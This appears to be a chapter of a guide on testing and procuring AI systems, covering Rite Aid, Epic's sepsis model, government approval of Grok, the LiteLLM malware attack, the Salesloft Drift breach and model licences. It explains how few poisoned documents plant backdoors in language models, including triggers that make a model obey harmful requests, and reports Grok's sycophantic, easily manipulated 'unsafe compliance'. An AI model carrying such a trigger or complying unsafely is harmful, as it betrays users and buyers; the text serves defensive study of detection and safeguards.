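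The size of the watchlist probably made things worse. Suppose, for illustration, that a system wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, and the watchlist has 20,000 photographs. Each visitor then faces 20,000 comparisons:

Chance of a false alert per visitor = 1 − 0.999999^20,000 ≈ 2%

A store with 1,000 visitors a day would get about 20 false alerts a day. If the seller had tested the same system with a watchlist of 100 people, it would have seen about one false alert per 10,000 visitors. Rite Aid had at least tens of thousands of people on its watchlist and told its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". Comparing visitors only with people nearby stores had added would have reduced false alerts, and Rite Aid might have thought of this if it had counted them during the trial.

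Even if a seller had provided a good test result, Rite Aid would still have needed to test the system with its own photographs, cameras and customers. The first seller had warned Rite Aid that photograph quality was extremely important, but Rite Aid often used blurry or badly lit photographs.

The FTC alleged that employees acting on false alerts followed customers, searched them and accused them in front of their families. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. In another case, they called the police on a Black woman after the system matched her to a photograph of what employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Alerts were significantly more likely to have low scores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, and Rite Aid never checked whether accuracy varied with race or sex. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed only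 one risk, the reaction of the media and customers.

The FTC filed the complaint and a proposed settlement together in December 2023, so no court tested the allegations at trial. The settlement would ban Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. The company would also have to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, according to the FTC's announcement. Before using another automated biometric security system, it would need solid proof of accuracy, and it would have to shut the system down if errors put customers at risk, according to the FTC's guidance for businesses. Rite Aid was bankrupt at the time, and the settlement needed court approval.

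Rite Aid welcomed the settlement but said it fundamentally disagreed with the facial recognition allegations. It described the programme as a pilot in a limited number of stores and said it had ended the pilot more than three years earlier, before the FTC began investigating. The FTC said the programme covered hundreds of stores.

### US hospitals and the Epic Sepsis Model

Hospitals that bought a sepsis warning system from Epic Systems, a large American seller of electronic health record software, at least had the seller's accuracy figures. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if they get antibiotics early. Epic's model calculated a risk score from a patient's records and could alert staff when the score rose. Epic had developed it from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of US hospitals used it.

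Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Patients developed sepsis during 2,552 of them. The model's AUC was 0.63, well below the range Epic had reported.

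The AUC doesn't tell a hospital how many alerts its staff will have to deal with. Wong and colleagues therefore also looked at what happened with the alert set at a score of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended:

- Patients with an alert: 6,971, or 18% of all stays
- Sepsis cases with an alert: 843 of 2,552, or 33%
- Alerts that were correct: 843 of 6,971, or 12%

The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and staff would have had to check about eight patients for each case it caught. A patient with an alert was less than twice as likely to have sepsis as a patient chosen at random. Doctors had also spotted most of the 843 cases the model caught. Only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics in time, so the hospital would have had to respond to about 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment the model might have sped up.

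Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's may come from how each defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes, which hospitals assign for payment, while Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria. The patients and the hospitals' habits also differed. A hospital could not have separated these causes from Epic's figures alone, but it could have avoided the problem by running the model in the background on its own patients and comparing the scores with the patients' diagnoses.

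Epic disputed the findings, arguing that Wong and colleagues had taken a hypothetical approach and left out the tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model. Tuning could have changed the number of alerts. But if a hospital only changes the alert threshold, it gets either more detected cases and more false alerts or fewer of both, and the AUC stays the same.

A weak score can still help patients if the hospital uses it well. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. Doctors and a pharmacist received the model's alerts for only one group of patients. Those patients typically got antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group. The trial tested the alerts together with the staff who responded to them, in one emergency department, so it does not contradict the results from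 Michigan's wards.

The health news site STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model, adopting a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and recommending that each hospital train the model on its own data before using it. Local training should reduce the mismatch between the patients in the seller's training data and the buyer's patients. But it leaves each hospital with a slightly different model, so one hospital's test results are a less reliable guide to how the model will do at another.

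Timing mattered as much as the choice of patients. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) examined about 77,000 hospital stays at Michigan. Epic's model had an AUC of 0.87 using scores from the patient's whole stay, 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and about 0.5 using only scores from before doctors first appeared to suspect it. The model seems to have been picking up signs that doctors were already worried, such as the tests they ordered. A buyer of any early-warning system should therefore count only the warnings that arrive before its staff would have acted anyway.

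### The US government and Grok

The US General Services Administration (GSA) buys products and services for federal agencies, and in 2025 it set up a team to test AI models. Its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, described the method in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. The team would test a model without a system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot's operator gives it), then with an ordinary one, and then with a "negative" one. A safety board would consider the results, and GSA would approve or reject whole families of models. GSA was also launching USAi, a platform where federal employees could try out models. A model had to go through three evaluations before joining the platform, covering safety, performance and resistance to attack, according to FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies*.

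This method was particularly useful for testing xAI's chatbot Grok. In July 2025, Grok had posted antisemitic and pro-Hitler messages on X, apparently after someone added an instruction to its system prompt to "not shy away" from certain claims. By testing Grok with different prompts, GSA could find out how much of the problem came from the model and how much came from its instructions.

GSA had been planning a deal with xAI, but Wired reported that it fell through after those posts. Two of Wired's sources believed the posts were the reason, according to FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*. GSA responded that it applied the same due diligence to every company and that a model's absence was not a final decision. Later that August, Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, told staff by email that Grok "needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH". The schedule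 is GSA's list of products that agencies can buy, and "WH" is the White House. The email appeared in Wired, and Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved* quotes it.

In September GSA announced that agencies could each get Grok for 42 cents until March 2027. In FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*, a GSA official explained that the safety team had analysed Grok 3 and Grok 4, tried to reproduce the reported failures, looked for their cause and tested for systemic bias. The official said the office of GSA's chief data officer then concluded that agencies could use Grok 4 within the team's guidelines.

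GSA had tested the AI system, which Rite Aid allegedly never did, and had based its tests on a known incident. But the official gave no failure rates or pass mark, and mentioned tests of only Grok 3 and Grok 4, although the deal that GSA announced also included Grok 4 Fast. Gruenbaum's email shows that a senior official wanted Grok on the list weeks before GSA announced the result. It doesn't prove that the testing was a formality, because Grok 4 may have met the guidelines on its merits.

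The following February, a less favourable GSA assessment became public. *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reported that a GSA team had sent senior officials a report on Grok's safety problems. The team had concluded that the failures showed "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" and were not limited to unusual cases. Wilkins's *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk’s Erratic and Sycophantic Grok Being Deployed*, which draws on the same reporting, says that GSA staff considered Grok too sycophantic and too easy to manipulate, and that their concerns reached the head of the agency.

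"Unguarded" presumably means without a protective system prompt or filters. If so, both assessments could be right, because Grok might pass only with safeguards in place. An agency buying Grok would then need to know which safeguards GSA assumed, just as a car maker needs to know what a chip supplier assumed about the car.

Gruenbaum said GSA rigorously evaluated advanced models, including xAI's, and had followed its established procedures in deciding to keep Grok on the schedule. However, GSA had kept Grok off USAi, the government's own platform for trying out models, largely because of safety concerns, according to the Journal's sources. Federal agencies could therefore buy Grok but could not try it there.

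The Pentagon went further in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would go live inside the department, days after Grok's sexualised images of real people caused an international outcry, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026). In February the Pentagon agreed to use Grok in classified systems. By May, xAI was one of seven companies with models on the department's classified networks, according to Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026).

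The Pentagon had received several warnings by then. The Journal's sources said a classified National Security Agency review in November 2024 had found security concerns with Grok that did not apply to other models. The Pentagon's responsible AI team had circulated memos about Grok's safety. The team's chief, Matthew Johnson, resigned in February 2026, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought. People who had reviewed Grok for the government also said it was more vulnerable to data poisoning than other models.

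The Pentagon's spokesman said the department was excited to work with xAI and looked forward to deploying Grok. Officials had also found Grok good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games. The terms xAI accepted were another attraction, unrelated to test results. Anthropic's Claude had been the only model in the military's most sensitive systems, but Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use it for "all lawful purposes", objecting in particular to mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. xAI accepted that standard, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026).

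The Pentagon did not necessarily ignore the evidence. Most of the account comes from anonymous sources, and the 2024 review examined a version of Grok more than a year older than the one the Pentagon was adopting. The department may also have run its own tests or added safeguards without announcing them. In a March 2026 letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether the department had put Grok through its usual testing and whether it had required fixes for the problems that GSA and the National Security Agency had raised (Warren, 2026).

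At least one federal buyer turned Grok down. In April 2026 xAI lost a bid to build a Grok product for the Department of Veterans Affairs. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the chatbot had not met the department's requirements.

GSA has since used Grok and Google's Gemini to run America.gov, a public chatbot that the White House launched in September 2026. On its first day, the chatbot told the Associated Press that official sources showed no fraud large enough to change the result of the 2020 election. Stan (2026) reports in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* that it was refusing political questions within hours. An approved system's behaviour can thus quickly become different from what its testers saw.

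A new GSA contract clause, effective from 19 October 2026, partly deals with such changes. Agencies can run automated assessments of a language model's safety, truthfulness and bias, and can suspend its use at any time, but it is up to them whether to suspend a model that does badly. The seller has seven days to report a material change that weakens the model's safeguards or makes its answers less truthful, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. For existing contracts, the contracting officer decides whether to add the clause.

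### Comparing the failures

Rite Aid's alleged failure would have been the easiest to prevent. It was already running a trial, and its employees only had to note which alerts were wrong. Hospitals that relied on Epic's figures were relying on a test that used other hospitals' patients and a different definition of sepsis. To run its own test, a hospital needed its patient records and someone able to analyse them, which a large university hospital has and a small rural one may not.

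More testing might have made little difference to the government's decisions on Grok. Several teams had already found problems, but the decision-makers also cared about speed, price, the White House's wishes and the terms xAI would accept. A buyer can legitimately accept a known risk for such reasons. The danger is that it does so without saying which risk it has accepted or who will deal with it.

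These three cases can't show how common each kind of failure is. They became public because a regulator sued, researchers had access to patient records, and officials talked to journalists. Companies seldom make the news when they test a system properly and reject it, or when they skip the tests and nothing goes wrong.

The company buying the customer-service agent could guard against all three failures by writing one page before the tests begin. The page would specify which customers' requests the testers must use, how many serious failures would stop the launch, and who may overrule that result. To overrule it, that person would have to sign a statement giving their reasons and listing the safeguards the agent must have before it talks to customers.

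## Tracing components and checking for tampering

A system that passes its tests may still contain a part that someone has tampered with. An AI product combines weights, training data and code from many sources, and its seller may have written little of it. Software companies have long had the same problem, because most programs include packages that strangers wrote. A buyer of AI can borrow several of their practices, and a recent attack on an AI package shows how those practices work.

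### The LiteLLM attack

LiteLLM is a free software package that lets an application send requests to many companies' AI models in the same way. Developers install it 15 to 20 million times in a typical week from PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two versions containing malware that collected passwords, cloud access keys and other credentials.

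According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the malicious versions were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, and users downloaded them more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives a time of about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate, since PyPI runs the registry and published a timeline of the uploads, reports and removal.

LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner it used when preparing releases. They used a stolen credential to bypass the normal release process and upload their own versions directly to PyPI, so they didn't need to change LiteLLM's source code.

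Many users were exposed because they had set their systems to install whatever version was newest. PyPI's figures give a rough idea of how many:

119,000 downloads ÷ 152 minutes ≈ 780 a minute

780 ÷ 1,700 (the usual number of installations a minute) ≈ 46%

A company can avoid this with a lock file, which lists the exact version of each package and its hash. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The attack did not affect customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged server, because its developers had specified exact package versions in advance. PyPI also suggests waiting a few days before installing any new release, except for urgent security fixes, and three days would have been more than enough to avoid this attack.

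Some companies were using LiteLLM without knowing it, because other AI packages install it automatically. A company that keeps a bill of materials for each product (a machine-readable list of its components, models and datasets) can search them all for LiteLLM in minutes.

A program can also do the search. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, identifies the package and the two malicious versions in a form that a program can compare with a bill of materials. The entry appeared more than five hours after the attack began, when PyPI had already blocked both versions. That was too late to prevent the theft, but users could learn from the entry which passwords and keys they had to replace.

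Build provenance, a record of the source code and build system that produced a file, might have stopped the attack earlier. The malicious versions of LiteLLM had not come through the normal release process, so a user who accepted only releases with provenance from that process would have rejected them. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework grades provenance. Level 1 requires that a record exist, level 2 that a hosted build service generate and sign it, and level 3 that the service also have strong protections against forging the record or tampering with the build. Since the attack, LiteLLM has adopted a PyPI feature that replaces long-lived passwords with short-lived ones and helps users spot releases published in an unusual way.

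### A sample record for a model

The two main formats for bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, now cover AI. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) explains that CycloneDX treats a model as a component with its own origin and licence obligations, while SPDX is adding ways to describe models, datasets and the relationships between them.

Suppose the seller built the customer-service agent by retraining an openly released model, here called Base-8B, on customers' conversations. A short record might contain the following entries. The real file would hold the same facts in machine-readable form.

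| Entry | Sample record | What the buyer does |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Support-Agent 3.1, released 14 September 2026 | Checks that this is the version it tested |
| Hash of the weights | 7c1e…a90f | Recalculates the hash from the files it received |
| File format | Safetensors | Refuses formats that can run code |
| Base model | Base-8B, revision 2, with its hash | Gets the same revision from the original developer and compares the two |
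| Training data | 40,000 conversations from the seller's customers; 10,000 complaints from a public dataset with a share-alike licence | Asks how the seller got permission and who could edit the data |
| Model's licence | Apache 2.0 | Compares it with the licences of the base model and the data |
| Software | LiteLLM 1.82.6 and 41 other packages | Searches for known vulnerabilities |
| Signature | Made with the seller's release key | Verifies it |

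This record lists LiteLLM 1.82.6, the last version before the attack, so that entry is fine. The buyer should ask the seller about the licences, because the dataset's share-alike licence requires anyone who adapts the dataset to keep the same terms, while Apache 2.0 is far more permissive. The seller may have a good answer, since lawyers disagree about whether a trained model counts as an adaptation of its data. The record also omits Base-8B's training data, so the buyer needs a second record from Base-8B's developer.

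The file format matters because, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out, an attacker can hide malware in a model file so that simply loading the model runs it. Python's older "pickle" format allows this because a pickle file can contain instructions as well as data. A safetensors file holds only the weights and a description of how to arrange them. But some models also require the buyer to run custom code, which needs its own inspection.

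A buyer with hosted access can't recalculate the hash, but it can ask for the record and for a contract term requiring the seller to send an updated record whenever an entry changes.

### What a valid signature proves

To sign a model, the seller calculates a hash of each file, lists the hashes and signs the list with a private key. The buyer checks the signature with the seller's public key, then recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, the buyer knows that its files are the ones that someone with the private key signed.

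The buyer cannot tell from a valid signature whether the agent is safe, whether the training data was clean or whether the seller filled in the record honestly. The signature will be valid even if the seller unknowingly signs a model that contains a backdoor, or if a thief steals the private key and signs a different model.

The buyer must also get the public key from a place that an attacker can't easily change. Otherwise an intruder could replace both the software and the key, and the signature check would still pass. LiteLLM, for example, now signs its packaged servers and recommends fetching the public key from one fixed point in its code history.

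Build provenance is harder to confirm for a model than for ordinary software. After the attack, LiteLLM checked its earlier releases by comparing each one with the source code. A buyer can't do the same with a model's weights, because retraining a large model is expensive and rarely reproduces them exactly. A provenance record can still identify the data and training program, but the buyer has to trust the system that generated it.

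### Tracing a model to its base

A buyer needs to know which earlier models an AI model was built from, because it can inherit their defects and licence terms. On Hugging Face, a publisher can name the base model in the new model's description. The buyer follows these entries back until it reaches a model trained from scratch. At each step, the buyer should record the exact revision, since a developer may release several under one name.

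Publishers fill in these entries themselves, so they can leave out a parent or name the wrong one. A buyer with both sets of weights can compare them. Retraining usually changes a model's weights only slightly, while models trained separately from random starting points have largely unrelated weights. If Support-Agent's weights are very close to Base-8B's, the seller's account is probably true. A large difference is weaker evidence that the account is false, because someone can make a copy look unrelated by reordering its internal units or retraining it heavily.

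A tester without access to the weights can send both models the same unusual prompts and check whether their answers agree more often than those of unrelated models. The comparison with unrelated models is essential because any two good models will agree on well-known facts, such as the capital of France. Even a strong match doesn't prove that one model came from the other's weights, since both may have been trained on the same data, or one may have been trained on the other's answers.

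Licences often get lost between a dataset and a finished product. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Where all three had one, permissive licences were still in place at the application 95.1% of the time, compared with less than 7% for every type of licence with stricter conditions.

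A buyer might find a case like all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a popular language model used by 1,656 applications in the study. The model is labelled Apache 2.0, but of its 21 declared training datasets, nine had no licence and three had share-alike licences.

Some of the missing conditions concern safety. Certain AI licences forbid uses such as surveillance or medical decisions. The code-writing model StarCoder has an AI-specific licence, but of the 321 applications built on it that declared a licence, 314 did not carry it forward. This doesn't prove that anyone broke the licence, because an application's declared licence may cover only its own code. But a company buying the application could easily miss a restriction that still applies.

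The licence text is often missing too. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt and colleagues found that 95.8% of models with permissive labels lacked the full text, which these licences require people to pass on. A buyer should ask for the text itself and save a copy.

Checking every dataset would take a long time, so a buyer can start with well-known unlicensed ones, such as ImageNet-1K, The Pile and BookCorpus. *Don't Trust the Label* found that the top 10% of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model with a declared licence used data without one. This approach works only if the developer names its datasets, and the metadata lists them for just 7.1% of models on Hugging Face.

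### How few documents can poison a model

An attacker can tamper with a model without touching its files, by planting text where its developer collects training data. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest experiment on such poisoning, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish when given a particular phrase.

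With 250 documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size. With 100, it did not work reliably in any. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, or fragments of words, so they made up a tiny part of the largest model's training data:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

Earlier research assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison. In this experiment, the 13-billion-parameter model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest model, yet the same 250 documents were enough to poison both.

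In a second experiment, closer to the case of the customer-service agent, Souly and colleagues retrained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with examples that taught it to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. A seller that retrains a model on data from outside contractors should therefore know who wrote each batch, because a large amount of good data won't necessarily cancel the effect of a little bad data.

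The study's backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is easy to achieve and would be easy to notice. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives realistic safety training later. When they continued training one group of poisoned models on clean data, the backdoor gradually weakened. The study is good evidence that an outsider could plant a simple backdoor with few documents, but it doesn't show that anyone has done so in a commercial model.

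### Looking for a backdoor

The buyer's 30,000 test conversations would almost certainly miss a backdoor with an unusual trigger, because none of them would contain the trigger. A buyer with access to the model's weights can look for other signs of a backdoor.

One method for detecting backdoors is a scanner that Microsoft released in February 2026. A backdoored model tends to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so the scanner first gets the model to reproduce memorised text. It then picks out suspicious phrases and checks whether they affect the model as a trigger would, for instance by making it ignore the rest of the prompt. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reported few false alarms. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it can miss other kinds of backdoor.

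The first step can fail when the trigger isn't a specific phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The model generated 512 texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. The test covered a single model and didn't use the whole scanner, but it suggests that scanning for phrases is a poor way to find this kind of trigger.

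*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared detection methods on a larger scale, with about 800 backdoored models of up to 70 billion parameters. Its best method for finding triggers tried about 24,000 words and word fragments and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 groups of tests. However, the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, and a buyer could not be sure that their own list included it. Other strings also made some models misbehave, so a high-ranking candidate was not proof of a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues concluded that no method reliably found every backdoor.

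A newer method searches the model's weights for a backdoor's trigger, without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) used it to find part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. Both models tested were small, and the method did worse when the attacker had trained the model to evade it.

Buyers with hosted access have fewer options. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested whether repeatedly feeding a model's answers back to it as new prompts would eventually make the trigger appear. The detection rate ranged from 0% to 7% across six models.

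Theory suggests that better tools won't fully solve the problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest developer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can find, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. For buyers without the weights, the proof covers any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. For buyers with full access, it covers only particular training methods, which are much simpler than those used for today's language models.

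*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if an attacker plants a trigger rule only through the labels on training examples, a defender with the weights can work out the rule. The defender needs as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including inputs that set off the backdoor. This is compatible with Goldwasser and Kim's result because their dishonest developer plants the backdoor in other ways, such as altering the finished model. But a buyer usually has no examples of the trigger before something goes wrong, so Kaneko's result is more useful for investigating an incident than for approving a purchase.

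Removing a backdoor may sometimes be easier than finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proved that a defender can weaken or remove some backdoors without detecting them, although this depends on the model's task.

If the buyer of the customer-service agent has the weights, it should run a scanner on them, but it should also limit the damage a hidden trigger could do. Suppose a certain phrase makes the agent approve any refund. If a separate program blocks refunds above $200 until an employee approves them, and limits each customer to one refund a month, an attacker can't take much from any one account, even if the buyer never discovers the phrase.

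### The Salesloft Drift breach

A buyer can suffer a serious breach through the systems connected to a model even if the model itself has no backdoor. Drift was an AI chat agent that companies used to talk to potential customers. It held access tokens that let it into those companies' other systems without a password. Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, bought Drift in 2024.

An intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, from March to June 2025, according to The Record's *Salesloft*. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and explored Salesloft's and Drift's systems, then reached Drift's cloud account and stole customers' tokens.

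From 8 August, the intruder used the tokens to copy large amounts of data from customers' accounts with Salesforce, which stores companies' sales and support records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruder then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the intruder had also used Drift tokens to read email in a few Google accounts, and told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen.

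According to *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026), Google later said it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. They included the security companies Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks. This could happen without the chat agent giving a wrong answer, so no test of its conversations would have revealed the danger.

Each stage of the breach suggests a check for a company that licenses or acquires an AI agent.

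| What happened | What to check |
|---|---|
| Drift held tokens for many customers' systems | List every token, what it opens, who can use it and when it expires |
| The tokens allowed bulk copying of records | Give the agent access only to the records it needs, and block or limit bulk exports |
| The intruder added a guest user to the code account | Review users and automated tasks in code and cloud accounts, and remove any that nobody can explain |
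| Customers had left passwords and keys in support records | Search connected systems for stored credentials, then remove and replace them |
| The intruder used the tokens for days before anyone cancelled them | Set alerts for unusual activity, and practise cancelling all the agent's tokens at once |

The customer-service agent, for example, needs to look up one order at a time. If its token lets it download the whole customer database, the buyer should replace the token with a narrower one before launch.

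Making these checks only before the acquisition might not have protected Salesloft. The known intrusion began in March 2025, after Salesloft had bought Drift, so an investigation in 2024 could not have found it. It could have shown how many tokens Drift held and how well Drift protected them, but Salesloft would still have had to act on the findings and keep monitoring. An acquirer should replace the important credentials at closing, when staff and systems are changing hands, and repeat the review whenever it connects the agent to something new. A company that only licenses an agent can't inspect the seller's cloud account, but it can monitor its own side of the connection and disconnect the agent without waiting for the seller.

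## How foundation model licences divide the safety work

A buyer can disconnect an AI agent without the foundation model's developer, but the two companies share most other safety work. Standard terms don't list every task and who does it, so the buyer has to work out the division from who controls each part of the product.

### Who controls each layer

The safety work starts in training, when the developer teaches the model to refuse certain requests. It continues with filters, the system prompt, tools, age checks, monitoring and incident response.

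The table shows the usual split, which a contract can change. Here the buyer is the company that builds a product on the model.

| Layer | Direct hosted access | Access through a cloud company | Buyer holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | Developer | Developer, then the buyer if it retrains the model |
| Built-in refusals | Developer | Developer | Developer, but the buyer can strengthen or remove them |
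| Filters | Developer, plus any the buyer adds | Cloud company, plus any the buyer adds | Buyer |
| System instructions | Buyer, within the developer's rules | Buyer, within the cloud company's rules | Buyer |
| Tools | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer |
| Age checks | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer |
| Monitoring | Developer and buyer | Cloud company and buyer | Buyer |
| Incident response | Developer can change the model or suspend access; buyer can switch off its product | Cloud company can suspend access, but may need the developer to repair the model | Buyer; the developer can release a better version but can't recall the old one |

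A buyer can lose a safeguard just by changing how it accesses the model. For example, a company that moves its product from Azure to OpenAI's own service loses Azure's default content filter and needs to replace it or do without it.

When a model's weights are openly released, the safety work may fall to several companies that have no contract with one another. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub, gives the example of sexual images made of people without their consent. The model's developer can screen such material out of the training data, and a company that adapts the model can add filters. The hosting service can remove models tailored to making these images, and the application's developer can detect the images and let users report them. Partnership on AI warns that with so many companies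 involved, some responsibilities can be missed.

The buyer is responsible for age checks in every column because the model receives text or sound, which doesn't reliably show who sent it. The company that sells the product or runs the user accounts is better placed to find out. Microsoft uses age-based access controls and parental controls in its own consumer products, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026).

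If the customer-service agent runs on a hosted model, it may involve a third company, the model's developer. The developer trains the model, the seller writes the agent's system instructions, and the buyer decides which of its own systems the agent can use. The buyer should ask the seller to list one company as responsible for each of these layers, much as car makers and their suppliers do in an interface agreement.

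### How usage policies pass duties to the buyer

Developers rely on usage policies to control products that other companies build with their models. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, the customer and its users must follow Anthropic's usage policy. The customer must decide where a person should review the model's answers, and must warn users to check factual statements before relying on them. It must also answer Anthropic's reasonable questions about how it uses the model.

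Anthropic can suspend a company's access to its model if it reasonably believes that any user is breaking its policy. If the customer-service agent ran on that model, one shopper who got it to write scam emails would be enough, at least on paper, for Anthropic to cut off the whole service. The company running the agent should be able to block one user quickly and show that it has done so.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, require business customers to make sure their users follow OpenAI's technical documentation. A company that builds a customised version of ChatGPT is solely responsible for the instructions it writes and for any output based on them. A customer that uses agentic features must set limits, supervise the agent and take responsibility for its actions. A customer that switches off OpenAI's safety features can lose its indemnity against copyright claims.

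These duties are reasonable where the customer has control. Only the shop can decide whether its agent may issue a $500 refund. But Anthropic's terms say it expects customers to judge every answer before it is shown, and a shop with 5,500 conversations a day can't do that. It has to rely on filters, reviews of sampled answers and limits on what the agent can do.

Developers keep some of the safety work. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) commits the company to giving those who build on its most advanced models a summary of its test results and a list of remaining risks. Microsoft expects them to test further for risks that depend on how the model is used, such as discrimination. Because the framework is a published policy, a buyer that wants to enforce the commitment should include it in its contract.

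### Microsoft, OpenAI and the Deployment Safety Board

A very large buyer may get a say before a model is released. Microsoft, which has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, set up a joint review process with it in 2021. According to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response*, the two companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review by their Deployment Safety Board. The review took place before a model was first released or used in another product, and included work to discover what the model could do. The companies had used the process for several models, including GPT-4.

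Microsoft may have bypassed the board in 2022. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft did not have the board's approval. He said the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop the wider launch.

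A Microsoft spokesman denied this at the time, saying that the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI model and that a "predecessor" to the board had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's earlier statement that the joint board's processes dated from 2021, unless the board had since changed its form.

Other evidence supports parts of Kokotajlo's account. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India had apparently encountered the chatbot months before its disturbing conversations made headlines in February 2023. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026) reports that Rosie Campbell, another former OpenAI employee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India before the board evaluated it. Sworn testimony carries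 more weight than office talk, but it is unclear how much Campbell saw firsthand.

If the account is right, the board was weak because Microsoft could start a test without it. Two companies with a joint review board could prevent this by having the developer issue separate access credentials for each new model, and only after the board has signed its approval. The agreement should define even a small public trial as a release, because a chatbot can harm users in a trial as easily as in a full launch.

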